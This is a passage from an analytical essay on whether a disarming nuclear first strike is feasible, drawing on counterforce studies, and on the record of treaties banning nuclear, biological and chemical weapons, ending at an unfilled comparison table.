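Because there was no war, an annual risk of 5 per cent is now hard to believe, but 1 per cent is still quite plausible. Lundgren could therefore be right, and so could Waltz and Mueller.

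Most nuclear wars, especially in the 1950s, would have left many people alive to record them. This weakens the objection that survival proves nothing because nobody would be around to notice if humanity had died out. That objection is a serious problem for estimating the risk of extinction, but it matters much less here.

The bigger problem is that from about the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate after a first strike. Their restraint for most of those 77 years is therefore weak evidence about what either would have done if it could have attacked safely. The historian Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians are wary of drawing general lessons from the past. There are also very few relevant cases. The United States had no nuclear rival to disarm during its monopoly, and in 1961 it could not be confident of destroying all of the Soviet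 Union's weapons.

Even if both cases counted as chances for a safe first strike, they would prove little. Governments that took half of all such chances would still pass up two in a row a quarter of the time.

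## Technical studies: whether a disarming nuclear strike has been possible

Nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear power in a single attack, so military planners must calculate whether it would work. They start with how many weapons the enemy has and how many of those they can locate. Then they estimate how likely each attacking warhead is to arrive and explode, how close to its target it will land, and how strong the target is. They must also guess whether the crews of any surviving weapons could still receive an order to fire, and how much warning the enemy will get, because it may launch or move its weapons before the attack lands.

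### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, ten would survive. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000. To have even a 50 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.65 per cent chance of destroying each one.

Real failures might not be independent. Suppose instead that a surprise attack would destroy every weapon, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy sees it coming and fires all 200 first. The average number of surviving weapons is again ten, but the average alone doesn't show that this attacker has a 95 per cent chance of escaping retaliation and a 5 per cent chance of facing all 200 weapons.

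Nuclear weapons have become much more accurate since the Cold War. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* summarizes *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), an article by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on counterforce, or attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985, and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. The table applies those figures to 200 silos, assuming that warheads fail independently of one another.

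| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos surviving, 1985 | Silos surviving, 2017 | Chance that none survives, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 | almost zero |
| 2 | 166 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 | 82% |

In 1985 it would have taken 49 of these warheads to have a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo. Even that figure assumes the warheads wouldn't interfere with each other. A warhead that missed would still explode, and the explosion could destroy or deflect the next one, a problem called fratricide. Lieber and Press think accuracy has solved this problem because modern warheads may malfunction but should hardly ever miss, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. If the first warhead works, the silo is destroyed, and if it fails in flight, there is no explosion over the target to stop the second.

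A more accurate warhead can be smaller and can explode high enough above the ground to produce little fallout. According to Lieber and Press (2016), a large attack on either superpower's weapons in the mid-1960s would have left many of them intact and killed millions of civilians with fallout.

These are calculations from unclassified models. Engineers have measured the accuracy of missiles in test flights, but nobody has fired hundreds of them at once at an enemy who was trying to launch first. The improvement from 9 to 90 per cent is so large that moderate errors wouldn't change the conclusion about silos, but they could easily change whether the calculated number of surviving silos is two or zero.

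Lieber and Press conclude that cutting nuclear arsenals without also limiting the conventional weapons and sensors that threaten them could make a first strike more tempting. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, about ten of 1,000 targets survive, but only about one of 100. This adds to the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that states need closer monitoring as they approach zero weapons. But the conclusion depends on which weapons states give up, because giving up silos and keeping submarines could leave a smaller arsenal that is harder to destroy.

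### A surprise attack on Russia

Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, had already applied this method to an attack on Russia's entire long-range arsenal. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, where both sides have a second-strike capability. They concluded that the United States was close to escaping this condition and could conceivably disarm Russia or China. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) emphasizes that by disarming Russia they meant destroying every Russian strategic launcher.

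In Lieber and Press's model, the United States used 2,890 nuclear weapons against 799 targets, about 3.6 for each. The attack came without warning in peacetime, when Russia's submarines were in port, its mobile missiles were in their garrisons, and its bombers were on a few airfields. The United States had prepared its entire force without Russia noticing, and Russia could not launch before the first warheads landed. They thought that an attack on Russian forces already on alert would probably fail.

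In Lantis, Sauer and colleagues' *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), an exchange of letters about the article, James Wirtz objects that these assumptions determine the result before the calculation begins. He also argues that the United States might be able to surprise Russia in calm times but would have no good reason to. In a crisis it might have a reason, but Russia would probably have sent submarines to sea and moved its missiles out of their garrisons.

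Lieber and Press replied that none of their critics questioned whether the United States could carry out a disarming strike. That isn't a fair answer to Wirtz, who questioned the conditions that made such a strike possible. His dilemma also shows an important difference between real forces and those in Bostrom's scenario, which would be vulnerable even on alert. But this difference is only partly reassuring. If Russia could make its weapons much safer within a day, an American president who feared war would have a reason to attack before it finished, and Russia's precautions might look like preparations to attack.

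Wirtz argues that leaders would be more frightened by a few surviving weapons than tempted by the chance to destroy the rest. He cites an estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads could promptly kill 25 to 66 million people in American cities. Even a 5 per cent chance of that would mean at least 1.25 million expected deaths. Russia might also still be able to hit bases in Europe and Japan with hundreds of shorter-range nuclear weapons.

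The attacker would face other rivals afterwards. Wirtz points out that the United States would have used up nearly its whole arsenal and might briefly have fewer usable weapons than Britain, France or China. The two-player games leave out this reason for restraint, which could be strong for a state with several nuclear rivals, unless it could disarm one of them using only a small part of its arsenal.

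### Finding submarines

The attack in the 2006 model caught Russia's submarines in port. At sea, they would be safe only if the United States could not find them. According to the Belfer Center summary, American forces at times during the Cold War trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine.

Christopher Ford and David Rosenberg (2005) described how American naval intelligence worked out that the Soviet Navy meant to keep its missile submarines in protected waters near home, and how the US Navy planned to threaten them there. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2015) argued that the United States tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles more successfully than most scholars had realized. If they are right, the belief that submarines had made retaliation certain by the mid-1960s was too simple.

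Following a submarine is much easier than sinking a whole fleet before any of it can fire. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines would have only a 60 per cent chance of sinking them all, and a single survivor could carry dozens of warheads. The tracking happened, but the claim that it would have led to a successful attack is an inference.

This history is also hard to apply to modern submarines. Ludvik notes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data, so they could show how vulnerable submarines once were but not how vulnerable they are now. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, argue that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to doubt that America's own submarines would survive. These objections seem right. Better sensors, underwater drones and AI that searches their data might eventually expose submarines,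 but a navy that had learned to find them this way would have good reason to keep it secret.

If only one side can find the other's submarines, only that side might have a safe first strike, whereas in Bostrom's scenario whoever attacks first wins. The weaker side could not save itself by disarming its rival, but it might spread its weapons out, let more officers launch them, or prepare to fire on early warning. Each of these steps makes retaliation more certain but also makes an accidental war more likely.

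### Finding missiles on trucks

States can hide land-based missiles by moving them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data transmission have made mobile missiles much easier to find.

The sooner an attacker can strike after losing sight of a truck, the fewer warheads it needs. To estimate the difference roughly, suppose the truck can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction. Thirty minutes after a satellite loses sight of it, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is about 310 square kilometres. If one warhead can destroy a truck anywhere within 5 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 36 warheads after thirty minutes and at least four after ten. An attacker who could follow the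 truck continuously and redirect a weapon in flight might need only one.

To test the idea, Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network sensors could cover. As Ludvik points out, they admit in a footnote that the results don't carry over directly to Russia or China, which are far larger. The mapping also doesn't measure how well a real search would work against decoys and camouflage. Lieber told Inside Science that the volume of surveillance data was a challenge and that North Korea would have countermeasures. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats the missiles and the hunt for them as systems that evolve together. An advantage for the hunter might therefore last only until the missile crews learned about it.

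Planners may not know how many missiles to look for. In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had deployed ten or fewer intercontinental missiles. 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025) found this surprisingly low, because the country appeared to have 17 to 21 potentially complete mobile launchers and to be producing at least 27 more. If there were 20 missiles and planners knew of only ten, destroying all ten would still leave another ten.

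In 2019, Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* concluded that technology did not yet threaten the weapons that the two countries hide on submarines, trucks and aircraft. A 2022 memo published by the Stanton Foundation also says that a fully disarming strike is not yet possible. Carr and MacDonald of MIT accept that many technologies are improving but want much stronger evidence before calling this a new era. Their caution seems right for Russia and China. A small arsenal such as North Korea's is probably in real danger, though Ludvik observes that stronger states have considered disarming small nuclear powers before and that none of those crises ended in such an attack.

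### China's growing arsenal

In 2006 Lieber and Press described China's nuclear modernization as glacial and expected the balance to keep moving in America's favour. At about that time, Tom Sauer put China's arsenal at 80 to 130 weapons, only 30 of which could reach another continent. The Pentagon has since estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by mid-2024 and expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030.

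This has probably made China much harder to disarm. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target has about a 21 per cent chance of destroying every one of 30 targets, but only about a 1 in 5 million chance of destroying every one of 300. Sensors and warhead accuracy would have to improve a great deal to make up for the extra targets, and some of China's new weapons are mobile.

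Lieber and Press had warned that American progress might push Russia and China to build more weapons. The growth of China's arsenal fits that prediction but doesn't prove it, because China may also have wanted more weapons for prestige or to support its conventional forces.

The same buildup could look threatening from Washington. The United States would need many more warheads to be able to destroy both Russian and Chinese forces, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity*, suggest that the United States could avoid a new arms competition by rethinking its nuclear missions and reconsidering its ban on deliberately targeting civilians. The proposal is repugnant, but it follows Schelling's reasoning that weapons aimed at people, unlike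 those aimed at missiles, give their owner no reason to strike first.

### Missile defence

An attacker could also try to shoot down any missiles that survived its first strike. Suppose a shield has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each missile. On average it would let through 20 of 200 missiles, enough to ruin a country, but only one of ten, and it would have a 35 per cent chance of stopping all ten.

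The United States unveiled plans for an anti-missile system called Golden Dome in 2025. No anti-missile system has ever faced a large nuclear attack, so any estimate of how well one would work in such an attack is a guess. Defenders can test interceptors, but they can't be sure which decoys an enemy would use, and a single warhead that got through could kill more than a million people.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that building an effective missile shield could push rivals to strike before it is finished and they lose their deterrent. Fearon described this motive for preventive war, but here the rival would be attacking a country that could still retaliate, so its first strike would not be safe. To attack anyway, it would have to think that living with the other country's shield was nearly as bad as nuclear war.

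For this reason, a rival would probably try other responses first, such as building more missiles, building weapons that avoid the shield, or sabotaging the project. But these take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to do the work of human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To illustrate the danger, they imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its actual speed, lasting 31 hours. Rivals could adapt their forces if a working shield took 20 years to build, but they might not be able to if it took two, and attacking might then look like their last chance to avoid subjugation.

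### The cost to an attacker that nobody hits back

A first strike that prevented all retaliation could still harm the attacker if burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Rain could not wash the soot out, so it might block sunlight for years and cause crops to fail around the world. Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon, two scientists who study this effect, known as nuclear winter, called the result "self-assured destruction" in a 2012 article.

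Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could produce 150 million tonnes of soot and starve more than 5 billion people. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion. If these estimates are right, attacking first could be nearly as disastrous as being attacked.

Others doubt that so much soot would rise so high. In a 2018 study, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 small weapons. Most of the simulated soot stayed too low to cause lasting cooling. Robock's group replied that the area Reisner's team had modelled contained far too little fuel.

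The amount of soot in the stratosphere depends on how much material burns, how much of it turns to soot, and how much of the soot rises that high. These three factors multiply, so halving each would reduce 150 million tonnes to about 19 million. That would still be a catastrophe if the estimates of crop losses are right, since Xia and colleagues calculate that 16 million tonnes could leave roughly 900 million people without food. Scientists have observed smoke from large forest fires rising into the stratosphere, but never the effects of hundreds of cities burning at once.

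The figures for a full war also don't apply directly to a disarming strike. Many missile silos are surrounded by farmland or grassland, which has much less to burn than a city, so a strike that hit only silos might cause little cooling. But a real strike would probably also hit ports, airfields and command posts, some of them near cities. Exploding weapons higher above the ground would reduce fallout but could still start fires. Even without a nuclear winter, the immediate casualties could be enormous. Wirtz inferred from an older study of attacks on Soviet forces that the strike in the 2006 model would kill or injure roughly 25 million Russians.

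A large strike might therefore be safe for the attacker only if it were unusually clean. This would make a rational leader more cautious, but Bostrom notes that Cold War planners mostly ignored nuclear winter. In the earlier C/L calculation, suppose that without nuclear winter, C, the loss from attacking first, is a tenth of L, the loss from being attacked. A leader unaware of nuclear winter would then strike at a 10 per cent chance of being attacked. A leader who sees a 30 per cent chance of a winter that would add a loss as large as L would raise the estimate of C to four tenths of L, and the threshold for striking to 40 per cent.

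False beliefs about a rival's abilities can be dangerous too. Commentators in Russia sharply criticised the 2006 article, dismissing its method and speculating about why it was published, according to Safranchuk (2006) in *Beyond MAD*. But Lieber and Press noted that President Putin had vowed to spend more on defence to counter American nuclear superiority. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn that hype about emerging technologies already influences which weapons states test and field before any crisis begins. A government that wrongly believed its submarines had become detectable might put its other missiles on hair-trigger alert, giving its rival a real reason to fear an attack.

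## Case histories: attempts to prohibit weapons worldwide

If a new technology made a disarming strike reliable, the governments that feared it would have good reason to want a worldwide ban. States have tried many times to ban or limit dangerous weapons. A useful test of each attempt is whether the states involved could agree on terms, check compliance, punish cheating and finish in time.

### The Baruch Plan

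In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority to control the materials for nuclear weapons, an idea close to Bostrom's remedy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that this radical idea became official policy because people had just lived through a terrible war and expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in the next one.

A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced the first full version in March, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer leading its advisers. They assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could keep their own power plants, which the authority would supply with fuel. The authority would spread its reactors and factories among many countries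 so that none would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the facilities on their territory. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

Part of this plan relied on the authority "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which the designers wrongly thought was technically possible.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States in the UN talks, presented a tougher version in June. He told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His plan left most mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, and insisted that no great power be able to veto the punishment in the UN Security Council.

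Five days after the United States presented the Baruch Plan in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons. States would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto.

The Baruch and Gromyko plans put disarmament and control in opposite orders. Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs without a strong system to check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

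Small steps might have reduced the risk. With ten bombs, for example, the United States could have given up one each time the Soviet Union opened another group of sites, and neither would have lost much if the other stopped halfway. An American plan of December 1945 had already allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But the United States couldn't give up its engineers' experience in stages. If the authority had collapsed ten years later, American engineers who had already built bombs could have built more long before Soviet engineers finished their first.

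The veto probably mattered less than the attention it received suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had almost no strategic value, because only the threat of war could have stopped a great power that broke the agreement. It did matter for deciding who counted as a violator. In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without a veto, the Soviet government would have expected to lose most votes about its own conduct.

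Historians disagree about whether any plan could have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe think the effort failed for several reasons, each of which might have been enough. The two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda value, while Soviet leaders wanted good publicity and information about the American programme. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite a historian who thinks Baruch designed his plan as propaganda from the start. By contrast, the March plan's designers seem to have believed in it.

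Baruch's changes may have caused the plan to fail, but the milder version would have failed too if Stalin was determined to have a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on nuclear weapons throughout the talks. This doesn't prove that either would have refused every offer, since a cautious government would keep working until it had a deal it trusted. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so the question is hard to settle.

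The first Soviet nuclear test ended the American monopoly in 1949. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the UN commission dissolved in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957.

### A test ban with a hole in it

Governments next tried to stop nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) explains that inspections were necessary because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspections also gave the inspectors' government a chance to spy. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and no technical expert had calculated either one.

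A rough calculation shows what the four extra inspections could have achieved. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a test, three inspections would have had a 6 per cent chance of finding it and seven a 14 per cent chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one would have been about 50 and 81 per cent. Seven inspections would therefore have deterred a long series of tests much better than three, but a government could probably have hidden a single test in either case. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

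The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspection procedures, and they did not agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could usually detect from outside. It did not ban underground tests, which required inspectors to verify. The two countries then conducted more tests underground than they had conducted in total before the treaty. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

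The 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests has no end date. States agreed on a complete test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. In 2026 the United States accused China of testing secretly. Officials from the two countries have met quietly to discuss the charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

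### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

States found it much easier to agree on banning biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but the treaty created no inspectorate.

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization whose cover was making civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on tainted meat, and Western governments were suspicious but lacked proof. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme. President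 Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

Detection took much longer than the roughly seven years allowed in the earlier example from Fearon's model, and the punishment was weak. The United States could have ended its own cooperation, but it had nuclear weapons and little wish to rebuild its biological ones. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, a belief that inspectors might have corrected.

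Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Both objections had some merit, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a dishonest state could keep a small sample and grow a large stock only when it needed one.

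The Biological Weapons Convention had 189 members in late 2026 but still no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). A working group is preparing proposals on compliance, verification and other subjects for a review conference in 2027. The group had five negotiating days left after its August session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a system for reviewing new science, but they still disagreed sharply about how freely states should share biological materials and equipment.

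The UN secretary-general can also investigate suspected attacks with chemical or biological weapons. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked in October 2026 for a review of the rules for these investigations, which date from 1990. Some rules may well need updating, but a review could also give governments that fear an investigation a chance to weaken the rules.

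### Chemical weapons: inspectors and violators

States promised in 1925 not to use poison gas in war. Italy had joined that agreement but used gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas against China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. They had other reasons for restraint, but this pattern suggests that the threat of retaliation did much to enforce the promise. That threat would not restrain a state that could strike first safely.

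The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors also visit chemical factories, and a member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, though members have been very reluctant to request one. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

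Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both after the final deadline of 2012. The delay mattered little because each side could watch the other's stock shrink, and neither could have disarmed its rival with the weapons it had left. If a technology made a first strike safe, even one year's delay could be fatal to the state that disarmed sooner.

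Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American attack, after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Inspectors removed or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But the government had hidden some weapons, and investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine again. Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation in 2017. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets, and the treaty's other members suspended Syria's voting rights, but the government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The inspectors almost certainly left Syria with fewer chemical weapons, but they couldn't stop it from using those it had hidden.

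The OPCW had 193 members when its annual conference opened in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It is now helping Syria's new government deal with the country's old chemical weapons programme. Britain accuses Russia of still using chemical weapons, which Russia denies. A British official repeated the accusation in London in 2026 but also called the destruction of chemical weapons one of arms control's great successes, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. The accusation and the praise can both be true, because governments destroyed the large declared stocks, but a state needs only a small secret supply to poison people, and other governments have no reliable way to punish a permanent member of the Security Council.

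### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 solved the problem of agreeing on terms by treating states unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, so they could keep them, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. The other members promised never to acquire such weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear facilities. Any member may leave with three months' notice.

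This bargain was easier to reach than abolition because the strongest states gave up nothing immediately. Without it, many other countries faced the risk that their neighbours would get the bomb too. Some also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, and Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit, though it is hard to say how much they deserve. States with no interest in the bomb gave up little by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their restraint is weak evidence that it worked. South Korea and Taiwan did explore nuclear weapons after signing. The treaty made a weapons programme illegal and gave inspectors access, but both abandoned the effort mostly under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection.

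North Korea shows what can happen when pressure to comply fails. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. The Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that violates the treaty, but any of its five permanent members can block them, and the treaty allows those same five states to keep nuclear weapons.

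The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force with 191 parties, but in May 2026 its review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran spent much of the conference arguing over Iran's nuclear programme and the attacks on it. The parties failed to agree even though negotiators had already weakened the text by removing concerns about North Korea and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

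Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the last three failures each resulted from a single regional dispute. This is mildly reassuring, because a conference can fail over Iran or Ukraine even if nearly every member still wants the treaty. But the treaty's unequal bargain also depends on the nuclear powers reducing their arsenals. The nine nuclear states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about four fifths fewer than the superpowers had in 1986. China's total is now rising, and no treaty limits any of these arsenals.

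### New START and what followed

The last such treaty, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that on-site inspections stopped during the 2020 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending the data the treaty required.

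Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they kept to the limits anyway. They could do without inspectors for a while because satellites can photograph silos, bomber bases and submarines in port, and because a few hundred extra warheads would not have let either side disarm the other. Governments would find it much harder to go nearly six years without inspections if a few hidden weapons could decide a war.

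President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer, because he wanted a better treaty that included China. Russia wanted to count British and French weapons too. China had long refused to negotiate until the two larger powers made deep cuts.

No limit is obviously fair to the United States, Russia and China. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 warheads each, and China has somewhat more than 600. A ceiling of 1,000 would require the United States and Russia to give up three quarters of their warheads while allowing China to add hundreds. A freeze would keep China at less than a sixth of either rival's total. In November Trump said China had asked him to cut 2,000 weapons in exchange for stopping its buildup, which would still leave the United States with about three times as many as China.

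No binding agreement has replaced New START. In late September Russia said talks should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no limits or timetable. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

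The Arms Control Association notes that President Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. This was a hopeful sign because it could be a deliberate concession, but it might also mean nothing.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

Bostrom concedes that states cooperated well to protect the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that were destroying it, mainly those used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every UN member has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances that the original agreement and its early amendments covered.

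Substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) made it much easier to agree on terms. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits and could expect to sell the replacements. American officials had also calculated that the United States would benefit from cutting its own emissions even if other countries did nothing. By contrast, a state that disarms alone may leave itself defenseless against a rival.

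Trade measures discouraged countries from staying outside. Members could not buy the chemicals from non-members or, later, sell to them. Suppose replacing its factories would cost a country 10, and each member's refusal to trade with it costs 0.1. With 50 members, staying outside costs only 5, so the country stays out, but with 150 it costs 15, so the country joins. Each new member raises the cost of staying outside, and once membership passes 100, that cost exceeds the cost of joining.

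Rich countries also paid for much of the change in poorer ones, which received ten extra years to comply. If replacing its factories costs a country 10 but saves it only 4, a payment of more than 6 makes joining worthwhile. Payments would be less likely to persuade a state to give up a weapon it thinks it needs to survive.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one chemical banned under the ozone treaty had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government took action. Anyone can take air samples without entering a country. The ozone layer could also recover from a few years of cheating, but a country that discovered its rival's disarming weapon five years late might already have lost the war.

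### Do states ban only what they do not want?

A plausible explanation for the successful weapons bans is that the weapons weren't very useful. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons, the United States already had nuclear weapons, which were much more reliable. Poison gas works badly against troops with masks and protective clothing. If states banned these weapons because they could easily do without them, the treaties are little evidence of whether states would give up a weapon that could win a war in an hour.

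Attempts to ban more valuable weapons seem to support this objection. A treaty banning all nuclear weapons took effect in 2021, but no nuclear power has joined it. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The next month, a conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty and instead gave experts two years to draft an "instrument", which might not be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States and Russia, which are developing such weapons, have long resisted a binding treaty.

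The best counter-evidence is a 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, some of them new and expensive. Soviet leaders especially feared the American Pershing II, which they thought could destroy their command posts within minutes. The two powers therefore gave up weapons that they valued and associated with a first strike, and they allowed inspectors to check. But each still had thousands of other nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it.

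South Africa went further by dismantling its entire arsenal of six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991. Its leaders had once thought the bombs worth a great deal of money and secrecy, but the bombs had probably lost most of their value to the government before it gave them up. The Cold War was ending, foreign troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, and white rule was about to end.

The Soviet biological weapons programme counts against the simplest version of the objection, that states only ban weapons they don't want. Soviet leaders signed a ban on weapons they valued enough to build in enormous secret factories. They may have signed because they expected to get away with cheating. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a state doesn't want a weapon or that it will give it up.

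The objection can also become circular. If people conclude that a weapon had little value because states banned it, no successful ban could count against the objection. A fair test would use evidence from before the ban, such as how much states spent on the weapon and how often it appeared in their war plans. By that standard, the missiles banned in 1987 were valuable, and poison gas was at least important enough that governments stored tens of thousands of tonnes.

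A state might also value a weapon highly and still want to ban it. Suppose a government assigns a value of 12 to being the only one with a disarming weapon and 10 to nobody having it. It assigns −50 to both sides having it, because war would probably follow, and −100 to only its rival having it. It would prefer a ban to an arms race unless it put the chance of its rival cheating successfully above about 55 per cent. It would also be tempted to cheat, since it values being the only one with the weapon slightly more than nobody having it. It therefore has a strong reason to want a ban and a strong need for inspections.

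The objection seems right about complete bans. No group of rivals has ever given up all the weapons each believed it needed to survive. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on weapons they considered essential, but they always kept enough to retaliate.

### Finding causes in a few cases

These cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to know why some succeeded. The table gives rough answers to the four questions for each agreement or proposal.

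| | Agreed on terms? | Could check? | Could punish? | In time? |
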